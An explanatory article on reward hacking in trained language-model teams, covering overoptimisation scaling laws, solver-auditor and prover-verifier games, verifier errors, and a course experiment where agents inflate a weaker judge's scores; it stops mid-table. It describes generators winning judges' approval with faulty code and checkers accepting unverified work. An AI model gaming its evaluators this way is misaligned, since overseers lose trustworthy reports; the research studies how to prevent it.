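# Subagents Gaming Co-Trained Critics and Verifiers in Language-Model Teams

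## How language-model teams are trained and what gaming a critic means

A language-model team is a group of language models, or copies of one model with different instructions, that pass text to one another to finish a task. For example, one member writes a program and another looks for mistakes in it. Many teams use ready-made models with no training for their roles, but researchers have begun to train the members as well. A convenient method is to use one model's verdict as another model's reward, so that people don't have to check every output. The rewarded model may get better at the task, or it may only get better at winning the other model's approval, which researchers call gaming.

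### The roles in a team

One small programming exercise is to write a function that counts how often a short string occurs inside a longer one, including overlapping occurrences. The string "aa" occurs three times in "aaaa", starting at the first, second and third letters.

The generator, which some papers call the solver or proposer, writes a draft. Suppose the task is to count overlapping matches, and the draft is a one-line function that uses Python's built-in `count` method. The code runs and looks right, but `count` skips past each match it finds, so it returns 2 when counting "aa" in "aaaa". The critic reads the draft and writes an objection, ideally including that example. The verifier, or auditor, gives a verdict or a score on whether the draft is correct. The refiner uses the objection to rewrite the function as a loop that checks every starting position. The new version returns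 3, and the team submits it.

A judge is a model whose verdict the training procedure turns directly into reward. The judge can be a verifier inside the team or a separate model that only reads the team's work. Ground truth is a check that no agent in the team can influence, which here means unit tests that the agents never see.

The one-line mistake comes from *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford course project in which Park trained teams of coding models on scores from a smaller model that was never shown the tests. The smaller model gave the `count` shortcut 0.8 out of 1, even though the shortcut failed the tests.

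### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and has its weights adjusted slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The score can come from a program that checks the answer. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) also describes scores from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which outputs people prefer. In both cases the update uses only the score, so whatever in the output raised the score becomes more likely, whether it was a correct loop or a confident tone.

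Most of the experiments on teams use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or something close to it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate what score to expect, and GRPO does without it. (Textbooks call that extra network a critic too; it has nothing to do with the critic in a team.) GRPO samples several outputs for the same task and compares them with each other:

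advantage of an output = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

The update then raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the policy. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting from a reference model. This drift is calculated as KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

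Suppose the generator writes four programs for the string-counting task. The scores below are invented for illustration. The judge's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22.

| Program | Judge's score | Advantage from the judge | Tests | Advantage from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` shortcut with a confident explanation | 0.8 | +1.34 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Correct loop, no explanation | 0.6 | +0.45 | 1 | +1.73 |
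| Loop that stops one position early | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Program that crashes | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training favours only the correct loop when the tests supply the reward. When the judge supplies it, training favours the faulty shortcut about three times as strongly as the correct loop, because the judge overrates the shortcut. The judge ranks the other programs correctly, with the correct loop above the broken loop and the crash last.

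The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on tasks where the scores hardly vary. If the judge had given three programs 0.80 and the fourth 0.84, the fourth would have received an advantage of 1.73, the same advantage the tests gave the only correct program in the table. Late in training, when every sample already scores well, a judge that scores tidy comments slightly higher could therefore push the generator as strongly as tests that separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

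### Reward hacking, overoptimisation and sycophancy

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward's designers wanted to measure, or while making it worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) traces it to systematic errors in the reward signal. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of samples, but if a judge reliably overrates authoritative language, training can raise the reward by making the policy's language more authoritative. By this definition, a policy can game a judge without intending to deceive it or having any internal representation of it.

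Sycophancy means saying what the evaluator is inclined to approve instead of what is correct. A critic is sycophantic if it approves a faulty program because its supervisor tends to approve of positive reviews. Sycophancy can be a way of hacking a reward, but each can occur without the other. A model may keep a flattering habit from earlier training even when its current evaluator doesn't reward it. A model that writes a program to recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs is hacking its reward without flattering anyone.

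In overoptimisation, as training on a proxy (a stand-in for the real goal) continues, the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term for the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Gaming can begin well before that point, when true quality is still rising but the proxy reward is rising faster.

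Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They could not afford enough human labels for the many precise measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons between answers that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised models of the GPT-3 family against the proxies, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

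The proxy scores went on climbing as optimisation proceeded, while the gold scores rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the initial and the optimised policy, Gao and his co-authors fitted the gold score with two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets the rate at which exploitation reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning gain falls to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula, chosen on data up to n = 1,000, remained accurate when tested up to n = 60,000.

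Larger proxies had a smaller β, so overoptimisation set in more slowly, and more training data also helped. A larger policy did not overoptimise more than a small one. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy leaving the range of outputs on which the proxy had learned. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and that the curves might not hold for models that can. The result is therefore a better guide to how overoptimisation develops than to how large it is in today's systems.

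*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The same pattern appears when language models act as judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against judges that score without first reasoning. The policies' scores from those judges kept rising, while their scores from a stronger judge eventually fell.

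### Four ways to wire the reward

What an agent can gain by pleasing its evaluator depends on where the reward comes from.

Some teams are trained on ground truth. Hidden tests or a reference answer grade the final output, and the result is used to train every agent that contributed. Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *MALT*, value each draft and each critique by the share of correct final answers that followed from it. Credit assignment is difficult because a long exchange ends in a single outcome, and training has to establish how much each message was worth, as *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes. The simplest rule gives all agents the same final reward, but this invites free-riding, because an idle agent collects the full reward whenever its colleagues succeed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead compares the team's result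 with what it would have been without a given agent. When training uses ground truth, a generator gains nothing by winning over the verifier unless doing so leads to a program that passes the tests, though it can still be rewarded for exploiting gaps in those tests.

**A fixed judge** keeps the same weights while the agents below it learn. In Park's experiment, the judge read the team's conversation and code, and its score was the only reward. Because the judge doesn't change, an agent that happens to find one of its blind spots can keep exploiting it until the run ends. A critic's objections can help a judge notice a fault it would otherwise miss. Training by debate rewards a critic for raising such objections, but the critic then also has to satisfy a judge.

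A verifier can learn from known answers. Its score is the generator's reward, and it trains on the generator's latest outputs with correct labels attached. *DeepSeekMath* describes an early case. It trained a reward model on labels based on whether answers were correct, and in the iterative version it kept retraining that model on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10 per cent of older data. In this setup, a trick that fools the verifier raises the generator's reward only until the verifier has seen enough labelled examples of it.

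Gao and colleagues give a rough estimate of the gain from retraining the reward model. If a run of total distance d is divided into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, every stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k stages together give d(α − β log d + β log k). The gain over a single run is βd log k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up, and it must fail for very large k. It also assumes fresh human feedback at every stage, so it gives no reason to expect the same gain from a verifier that keeps updating without new labels. Knowing that the verifier is also being trained is therefore not enough to be reassuring.

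The effect of training with known answers also depends on which behavior is rewarded. Kenton and colleagues froze a generator and trained a second model on labelled solutions. The second model learned to classify solutions as right or wrong with reasonable accuracy when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading a fixed judge to reach the right verdict.

**Tasks without reference answers.** Many tasks have no reference answer. Kenton and colleagues mention summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values, and note that anyone who had correct labels would train on them directly. Without labels, an agent can be rewarded only for winning approval. If the verifier is also learning, from its own earlier verdicts or from agreement with other models, generator and verifier could drift together towards outputs that are easy to produce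 and easy to accept, while both rewards still looked good. Without an accuracy curve, developers also can't tell when quality has peaked and stop training there.

### Amplification and distillation

Concern about subagents that answer to a supervisor predates current training methods. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train models on tasks too hard for a person to judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. This step is called amplification because the person and the copies together do better than one copy alone. The model is then trained to give the team's answer by itself, which many writers call distillation, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round. In tests on five toy problems,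 such as finding the distance between two points in a network, a hand-written algorithm took the person's place, and the model learned almost as quickly as it did from the true answers.

In those tests the model imitated the team's answers, so there was no score to inflate. But Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications the model would instead be trained to maximise a reward function learned from the team. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) examines a similar method, in which the model is trained to win the approval of the person and the copies helping them. The argument for this method is that people recognise good ideas more easily than they produce them, so approval may teach a model things that no human would have demonstrated. But it also rewards the model for winning approval by fooling the person or hiding inconvenient facts.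 If the faults in bad ideas take a long time to appear, the method will look better than it is.

The loop makes this worse than an ordinary case of a fooled judge, because the supervisor of the next round relies on answers from the model that has just trained for approval. If that model has learned to mislead its supervisor, it could weaken the supervision of every later model. The *Overview* mentions one possible remedy, in which the person works out an answer before seeing the model's, and approval measures how close the two are. That brings the method back to something like imitation, and presumably loses much of the advantage of judging answers rather than producing them.

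### Measuring the gap between reward and truth

Park uses the over-reward gap, which is the judge's average reward minus the true success rate on the same outputs. If a judge gives a set of programs an average reward of 0.8 and half of them pass the tests, the gap is 0.3.

Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and treat a decline in it during training as reward hacking. It runs from 1 (every verdict right) through 0 (no relation to the truth) to −1 (every verdict wrong). With TP for correct outputs that the judge accepts, FP for wrong ones that it accepts, TN for wrong ones that it rejects and FN for correct ones that it rejects,

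MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The next table shows both measures for invented sets of 100 programs. In each row, 50 of the programs are correct, and a program earns a reward of 1 if it is accepted and 0 if it is rejected.

| Case | TP | FP | TN | FN | Over-reward gap | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| After training on the judge's verdicts | 48 | 32 | 18 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
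| Judge that tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row the numerator is 48 × 18 − 32 × 2 = 800 and the denominator is √(80 × 50 × 50 × 20) = 2,000. The generator solves no more problems than before, but the judge now accepts 80 programs instead of 50.

Neither the gap nor the correlation is enough alone. The coin-tossing judge has a gap of zero, but its scores are useless. A generous judge that adds 0.2 to every score shows a positive gap from the start, yet under GRPO the extra 0.2 disappears when the method subtracts the group's mean, so it rewards no particular behaviour. A gap that grows during training is therefore much better evidence of gaming than one present from the start. The correlation can also fall without any gaming. If the generator improves from 50 correct programs in 100 to 95, and the judge still classifies 80 per cent of correct and 80 per cent of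 wrong programs properly, the MCC drops from 0.60 to 0.31 even though the judge is as good as before. A falling correlation therefore has to be interpreted alongside the true success rate.

Both measures need ground truth, even if only the experimenters see it. Where no answer key exists, researchers often use a stronger model instead, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward model. The stronger model can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reason before scoring, and some of those policies also earned high scores from the stronger judge by exploiting its weaknesses.

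## What game theory predicts when a solver and its checker both learn

In Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments, one model learned while the reward model stayed fixed. If the verifier learns too, each agent's best behaviour depends on what the other is currently doing. Game theory studies such situations by looking for equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent could get more reward by changing its own behaviour while the other's stayed the same. Language models can reach one through training, without reasoning about rewards.

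### The solver–auditor game

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts an idea from the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. The model covers one prompt at a time. A solver gives an aligned answer with probability p_align and otherwise a misaligned one, such as a program that looks correct but doesn't work. An auditor checks the answer with probability p_audit. In the basic model, a check always reveals whether the answer is aligned.

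| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r_A | Solver's reward if a check finds the answer aligned, or if nobody checks | 1 |
| r_M | Solver's reward if a check finds the answer misaligned | −1 |
| Ω | Solver's extra gain from a misaligned answer, checked or not | 0.5 |
| r_catch | Auditor's reward for checking a misaligned answer | 1 |
| r_fp | Auditor's loss for checking an aligned answer (a false positive) | 1 |
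| r_audit | Auditor's cost for any check | 0.2 |

The extra gain Ω is an assumption. It stands for the pull towards plausible wrong answers that training on human approval can leave behind. The solver's expected utility is

U_solver = p_audit[p_align r_A + (1 − p_align) r_M] + (1 − p_audit) r_A + (1 − p_align) Ω

Collecting the terms that contain p_align gives p_align × I_solver plus a constant, where

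I_solver = p_audit(r_A − r_M) − Ω

This is the deterrence margin: the expected loss from getting caught, minus the gain from misalignment. When it is positive, training pushes the solver towards aligned answers. The auditor earns nothing unless it checks, so its utility is

U_auditor = p_audit[(1 − p_align) r_catch − p_align r_fp − r_audit] = p_audit × I_auditor

with an audit margin of

I_auditor = r_catch − r_audit − p_align(r_catch + r_fp)

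This game generally has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each agent always does the same thing. If the solver is always aligned, an auditor that always checks incurs r_audit and catches nothing, so it does better to stop. Without checks, the solver gains Ω by misaligning. The auditor then does better to check, because r_catch exceeds r_audit. Once the auditor checks, the solver does better to align, because r_A − r_M exceeds Ω, and the cycle repeats.

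There is, however, a mixed equilibrium, in which both agents randomise. An agent has no reason to prefer either behaviour only if its margin is zero. Setting the auditor's margin to zero fixes the solver's behaviour, and setting the solver's margin to zero fixes the auditor's:

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

p_audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

The solver's penalty therefore affects only how often the auditor checks, and the auditor's payoffs affect only how often the solver is aligned. The next table changes one payoff at a time. Undetected failure is the share of answers that are misaligned and unchecked, (1 − p_align)(1 − p_audit).

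| Payoffs | p_align | p_audit | Undetected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Harsher penalty for the solver, r_M = −3 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.525 |
| No charge for false positives, r_fp = 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Double reward for a catch, r_catch = 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The harsher penalty makes things worse. At the old rate of checking, it would deter the solver completely, but then the auditor would find too little to make checking worthwhile and would check less, until misalignment became worthwhile for the solver again. Agarwal and colleagues cite George Tsebelis's 1990 article on human law enforcement, *Penalty has no impact on crime*. In this model, the auditor's payoffs matter at least as much as the solver's penalty, provided the penalty is large enough to deter at all. If r_A − r_M were smaller than Ω, the solver would misalign even under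 constant checking.

### Why the pair may never settle

An equilibrium predicts the outcome of training only if training converges to it. Suppose each probability rises or falls at a rate equal to its agent's margin. With the example's payoffs, the two probabilities circle the equilibrium without getting closer. Starting from p_align = 0.4 and p_audit = 0.5, the probability of alignment swings between 0.15 and 0.65, that of auditing between 0 and 0.5, and that of undetected failure between about 0.24 and 0.72. If both agents update at once in steps of finite size, the circles widen. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) describes how two agents that each follow the gradient of their own reward cycle when the matrix governing their motion has imaginary eigenvalues, which are ±2i in this example.

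A developer who tested such a pair at one checkpoint could therefore get a very good or a very bad result from the same run. How quickly each agent adapts also matters, because a harsher penalty improves the solver for as long as the auditor keeps checking at its old rate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that rewards should change during training to keep the pair near the point where the solver is aligned and checks are rare. They tried this on two coding models.

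### How far the lesson about pay holds

In the table, dropping the charge for false positives looks like a free improvement. But that relies on checks that never err. Agarwal and colleagues also analyse a noisy version, in which the solver's chosen behaviour produces the opposite result with probability ε, and the judge that settles each audit condemns wrong answers with probability κ_tp and correct ones with probability κ_fp. The deterrence margin becomes

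I_solver = p_audit(1 − 2ε)(κ_tp − κ_fp)(r_A − r_M) − Ω

With the invented values ε = 0.1, κ_tp = 0.8 and κ_fp = 0.2, deterrence requires checks on 52 per cent of answers instead of 25. If the auditor loses nothing from false positives, its best strategy is to check every answer. The judge condemns 26 per cent of even a fully aligned solver's answers, so the expected reward from a check exceeds the 0.2 the auditor loses by making it. The solver stays aligned, but 18 of every 26 condemned answers are correct.

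The model also assumes that the auditor decides whether to check an answer before reading it. A real verifier reads the answer first, then decides whether to flag it. For this case, Agarwal and colleagues propose having a judge also review a random share of the unflagged answers and penalise the auditor for its misses. This sets a minimum review rate, so the solver's penalty can deter it again. With a perfect judge, a 10 per cent review rate and an auditor that never flags anything, the solver in the example is deterred once r_A − r_M exceeds 0.5/0.1 = 5. Random review does not guarantee deterrence, since an auditor that flags correct answers more often than wrong ones can still cancel it.

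This analysis omits two features of language-model training. First, the same weights answer every prompt, so the solver can't adjust its behaviour on one prompt in isolation, and there may be no setting of the weights that produces the equilibrium. Second, GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If those rewards take only two values, the normalized advantages are the same however far apart the values are, so tripling a penalty might not change the update.

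There is more direct support for the point about the checker's pay in work by Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*. Two language-model agents review each other's work, and the rule is to accept it only after reading the other's complete log. A limit on message length makes the log impossible to send, so the rule requires rejection. But if a verdict earns reward for matching the truth, an agent without evidence does best by accepting whenever its peer is right more than half the time. An extra penalty λ for accepting wrong work restores the incentive to reject only if it exceeds

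λ* = (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

where p is the peer's success rate. This threshold is about 11 at p = 0.87, the rate in their environment, 36 at 0.95 and 196 at 0.99. The better the solver gets, the less its checker gains by checking.

Luo and colleagues instead tied the reward to whether the evidence, a log, had arrived. Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, whether or not the work is correct. With the log, a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. After they trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work fell from 65 to 1 per cent on new task sequences. The method needs a program that can confirm the evidence arrived, which is easy when the evidence is a log and much harder when it is something like a convincing argument.

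### Prover–verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) rewards the checker, called the verifier, for reaching the correct verdict, whether yes or no. The verifier is too limited to work out the answers alone, and a more powerful prover sees each question and sends it a message. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer, and the prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". The prover therefore helps the verifier when the true answer is yes and misleads it when the true answer is no. A good protocol is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier of a true yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

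The result depends on which player moves first, meaning which one chooses a strategy while taking into account the other's best reply. The table assumes that the verifier commits to a strategy before it sees the question. Otherwise it could commit to always giving that question's answer, and the messages would be irrelevant.

| Order of moves | Are honest proofs an equilibrium? | Does every equilibrium give honest proofs? |
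|---|---|---|
| Verifier first | Yes | Yes |
| Both at once | Yes | No, the verifier may ignore all messages |
| Prover first | Not in general | No, the prover may send only noise |

When the prover leads, it can do better by sending a useless message than an informative one. In a small example, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answer is "no" for 0 and "yes" for 1. The prover can either send the input itself or always send a meaningless 2. If it sends the input, the verifier learns to answer perfectly and gives "yes" no probability when the input is 0, so the prover's loss is infinite. If it always sends 2, the verifier can do no better than an even guess, and the prover's loss is one bit. When the verifier leads, it can commit to accepting only valid proofs, and the prover's best reply is to supply one whenever one exists.

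Moving first is not enough, however, if the checker earns its reward from catching misalignment. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example could commit to a rate of checking. If it checked just over 25 per cent of the time, the solver would always be aligned and every check would lower the auditor's payoff. The auditor would do better by checking just under 25 per cent of the time, because the solver would then always misalign and every check would earn a reward.

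Anil and colleagues also tested what happens when prover and verifier share one payoff. One task used 10 × 10 images containing a red or blue plus sign. The verifier could see only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. In one version, the prover always argued for blue. In the other, both networks were rewarded for the correct answer. The researchers then tested each verifier by freezing it and training the prover, or the message itself, to get a "yes". The verifier trained against the prover that always argued for blue still rejected almost every false claim. It had learned to check the spot the prover indicated, and when there was no blue plus, the prover could only point to the most convincing patch.

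The verifier trained with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim. (The table headings call this a precision of zero, but recall was perfect, so the figure must be specificity, the share of false claims rejected, as the captions call it.) Two networks with a common payoff can settle on an arbitrary code, in which one signal means blue and another means red, so the verifier never has to look at the image. The code gives right answers as long as the prover is honest, so accuracy during training doesn't reveal the problem. The failure occurred even though the shared payoff depended on the truth. If a language-model generator and verifier were rewarded merely for agreeing, a stock phrase could come to mean "accept".

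These were small networks on toy tasks, and the image results come from the best of four runs. The theory also assumes that a perfect, deterministic verifier exists among the available strategies. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) proved that if the verifier may randomise and make occasional errors, the correspondence fails, so a verifier-first equilibrium need not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. They propose a protocol with several rounds of messages to repair this. A version of the original theorem for language models, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), also relies on a verifier that can reach zero loss, and no language model that grades essays or large programs comes close to that.

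In ordinary training, neither agent commits to a strategy. The generator improves its score against the current verifier, and the verifier then retrains on the generator's outputs. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analysed this loop for a policy and its reward model. They split the policy's full gradient into the usual part, which treats the reward model as fixed, and a "steering" part, which captures how the policy's current outputs will change the reward model when it is retrained. Standard training drops the steering part. The policy then exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting data can reinforce the errors instead of removing them, which they call alignment collapse.

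In small-scale tests, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Restoring an approximate steering term prevented collapse in those tests and produced better-aligned answers from a 1-billion-parameter language model. The proofs assume that the reward model has a single best setting of its weights, which neural networks don't have, and that it trains nearly to convergence between policy updates. The self-correction also depends on honest outside feedback, which lowers an overrated output's score at the next retraining. A policy that took this into account would avoid such outputs.

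### What a faulty checker permits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied in more detail the simpler case of a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. They call an accepted wrong answer a hack. Let A be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and h the share of those that are hacks. The reward depends only on A, while the share of correct answers is A(1 − h). If A rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while h rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward goes up by a third and correctness falls from 0.42 to 0.40. Correctness falls whenever 1 − h shrinks by a larger factor than A grows.

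To find when h grows, they give each group of answers a vector s, the direction in weight space that most increases the group's log-probability. With G for correct answers, H for hacks and N for rejected answers, the share of hacks grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second is never negative, and for given vectors it increases with h, so hacks that are already common tend to become more so. If a policy only chooses among three fixed answers (one correct, one hack and one rejected) by adjusting a separate number for each, the condition reduces to h > 1/2, and whichever accepted answer is already more common increases its lead. In a language model the answers share weights, and an easy hack can take over even if it starts as less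 than half of accepted answers. In one of the paper's simulations, correctness rose throughout when hacks began as 10 per cent of accepted answers, rose and then fell at 30 per cent, and fell throughout at 50 per cent.

Moya and colleagues also proved that the record of prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients from such training cannot reveal the problem, because it would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. A controller that uses only this record cannot guarantee fewer hacks without risking correct answers. The proof assumes that any accepted answer could be right or wrong. A monitor that can apply some arithmetic has outside information and can do better. The theorem therefore rules out finding a verifier's errors from its own scores alone, but not useful language-model monitors.

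It helps to audit answers occasionally to reveal whether they are correct. The proposed correction takes the direction that makes audited hacks less likely, removes any part that would change how fast acceptance grows, and adds the rest to the training update. If the correction is strong enough to overcome the pressure towards hacks, hacks decline and correct answers replace them. The guarantee assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy produces and that gradient steps are smooth and exact.

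A small experiment relaxed both conditions. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a string of digits according to rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying it was a hack that produced a wrong answer the verifier would accept. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from a mixture of 30 per cent correct answers, 30 per cent hacks and 40 per cent answers that the verifier rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 per cent were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2 per cent when only a quarter were.

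The second figure is encouraging because true labels are expensive. But there was only one trick to find, and any sample of audits would contain it many times. A team that discovers many rare tricks would be harder to correct. The verifier also stayed fixed, whereas one that learned would keep changing which answers count as hacks.

### When the team edits its notes instead of its weights

Some teams improve without any training by writing lessons from past attempts into a shared memory, with a gate that decides which lessons to keep. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, asked whether a gate can make that decision by reading text alone. They imagine two environments in which the agents write the same text, but the notes that help in one do harm in the other. For instance, "Worker B can take on more" is good advice only if worker B has spare capacity.

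Suppose the team's error is 0.3 in both environments, a helpful note halves it to 0.15, and a harmful one raises it to 0.65. A gate that receives only text must treat a note the same way in both environments. If it accepts the note, the average error rises to 0.40, and if it rejects every such note, the error stays at 0.3. The theorem extends this to any number of rounds and any text-only gate, however capable. After each round, the expected error in at least one of the two environments, though not always the same one, is at least as high as at the start. A gate that checks the actual outcome keeps only the helpful notes. If a fifth of proposals are helpful, the error falls by an average of a tenth per round, to below 0.04 after 20 rounds.

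This is a worst-case result, and Chen and colleagues say that it does not apply when the text proves the point, as in a fully checkable proof. A language model also has background information about which environment is more likely. In their tests with frozen models, a text-only gate was clearly useful, accepting 73 per cent of helpful notes and 35 per cent of harmful ones. A gate with access to outcomes accepted 85 per cent of helpful notes and 6 per cent of harmful ones, and left half as much final risk. Its remaining errors came from mismatches between the verifier's score and the real task. With an incomplete test suite, the guarantee covers only the score on those tests.

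## Experiments in which a fixed model judges the team

When the judge stays fixed, only the agents change during training. If the judge's scores rise while the true success rate doesn't, the cause must be what the agents have learned to write. Park's course project, the source of the `count` shortcut, used this design to study whether the rule for dividing the reward among a team's agents affects how much they game the judge.

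### A team with a weaker judge

Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved programming problems in a shared chat. Each copy had its own small set of trainable weights on top of a frozen model, so the three could learn different habits. A system prompt told them that the chat was private, but a weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, read the whole conversation and the final code and gave a score between 0 and 1. The copies took turns until one submitted an answer or the team had used eight turns. A separate program ran the real tests, and Park recorded the results without using them in training.

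The teams trained with GRPO on 200 short Python exercises, making four attempts at each. Park then tested them on 50 new problems from a benchmark called HumanEval+. Each condition ran for 240 steps and was repeated with five random seeds. One condition trained a single agent, and the other three trained teams under different credit rules:

- Shared reward gives every agent the judge's score for the team.
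- Individual grades come from the same judge, which also scores each agent's contribution separately.
- Counterfactual credit gives each agent the difference it made to the judge's score. To estimate this, the agent's contribution is generated again while the other agents' messages stay the same, and the judge scores the altered version.

Suppose the judge gives a team a score of 0.8. Replacing agent A's contribution with a new one from A lowers the score to 0.5, so A's credit is 0.3. Doing the same for B leaves the score at 0.8, so B's credit is 0. Doing the same for C raises the score to 0.9, so C's credit is −0.1. Under shared reward, all three would have received 0.8.

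| Condition | True pass rate | Judge's average score | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, individual grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The ± figures are standard errors across the five seeds. The team with counterfactual credit solved the most problems, even though the judge gave it the lowest score of the three. Its gap is smaller than the individual-grades team's by about four standard errors of the difference, and smaller than the shared-reward team's by about two and a half. With five seeds, the first comparison is fairly convincing but the second is only suggestive.

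The table does not establish that teams game a judge more than individuals do. The gap is 0.09 larger for the shared-reward team than for one agent, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.11. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did find worse behaviour in teams, but its agents had no further training on a judge's scores.

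Park also concludes that the effect of the credit rule grows with training, but the held-out results support this only weakly. Between steps 120 and 240, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 under counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 under individual grades, so the difference between the two rules grew only from 0.21 to 0.22. The training problems provide better evidence, because the two gaps started out similar there and then separated.

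### Why counterfactual credit might have helped

Park argues that counterfactual credit ties an agent's reward to its real effect. However, the credit measures only the agent's effect on the judge's score, so agent A still earns 0.3 if it contributed a confident explanation of a faulty program.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proves that subtracting a counterfactual reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, provided that the counterfactual doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. The subtraction can make training less noisy, but on average training still pushes the agent towards whatever raises the original reward. If that reward is a gameable score, the theorem gives no reason to expect less gaming.

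However, Park's rule differs from the theorem's. According to the project report, it multiplies the team's GRPO advantage by each agent's credit. The next table applies this rule to two invented attempts from a group whose judge scores were 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Attempt and agent | Judge's score | Score with a new contribution | Credit | Team's advantage | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
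| Best attempt, agent A | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +1.34 | +0.40 |
| Best attempt, agent C | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +1.34 | −0.13 |
| Worst attempt, agent A | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.34 | +0.54 |
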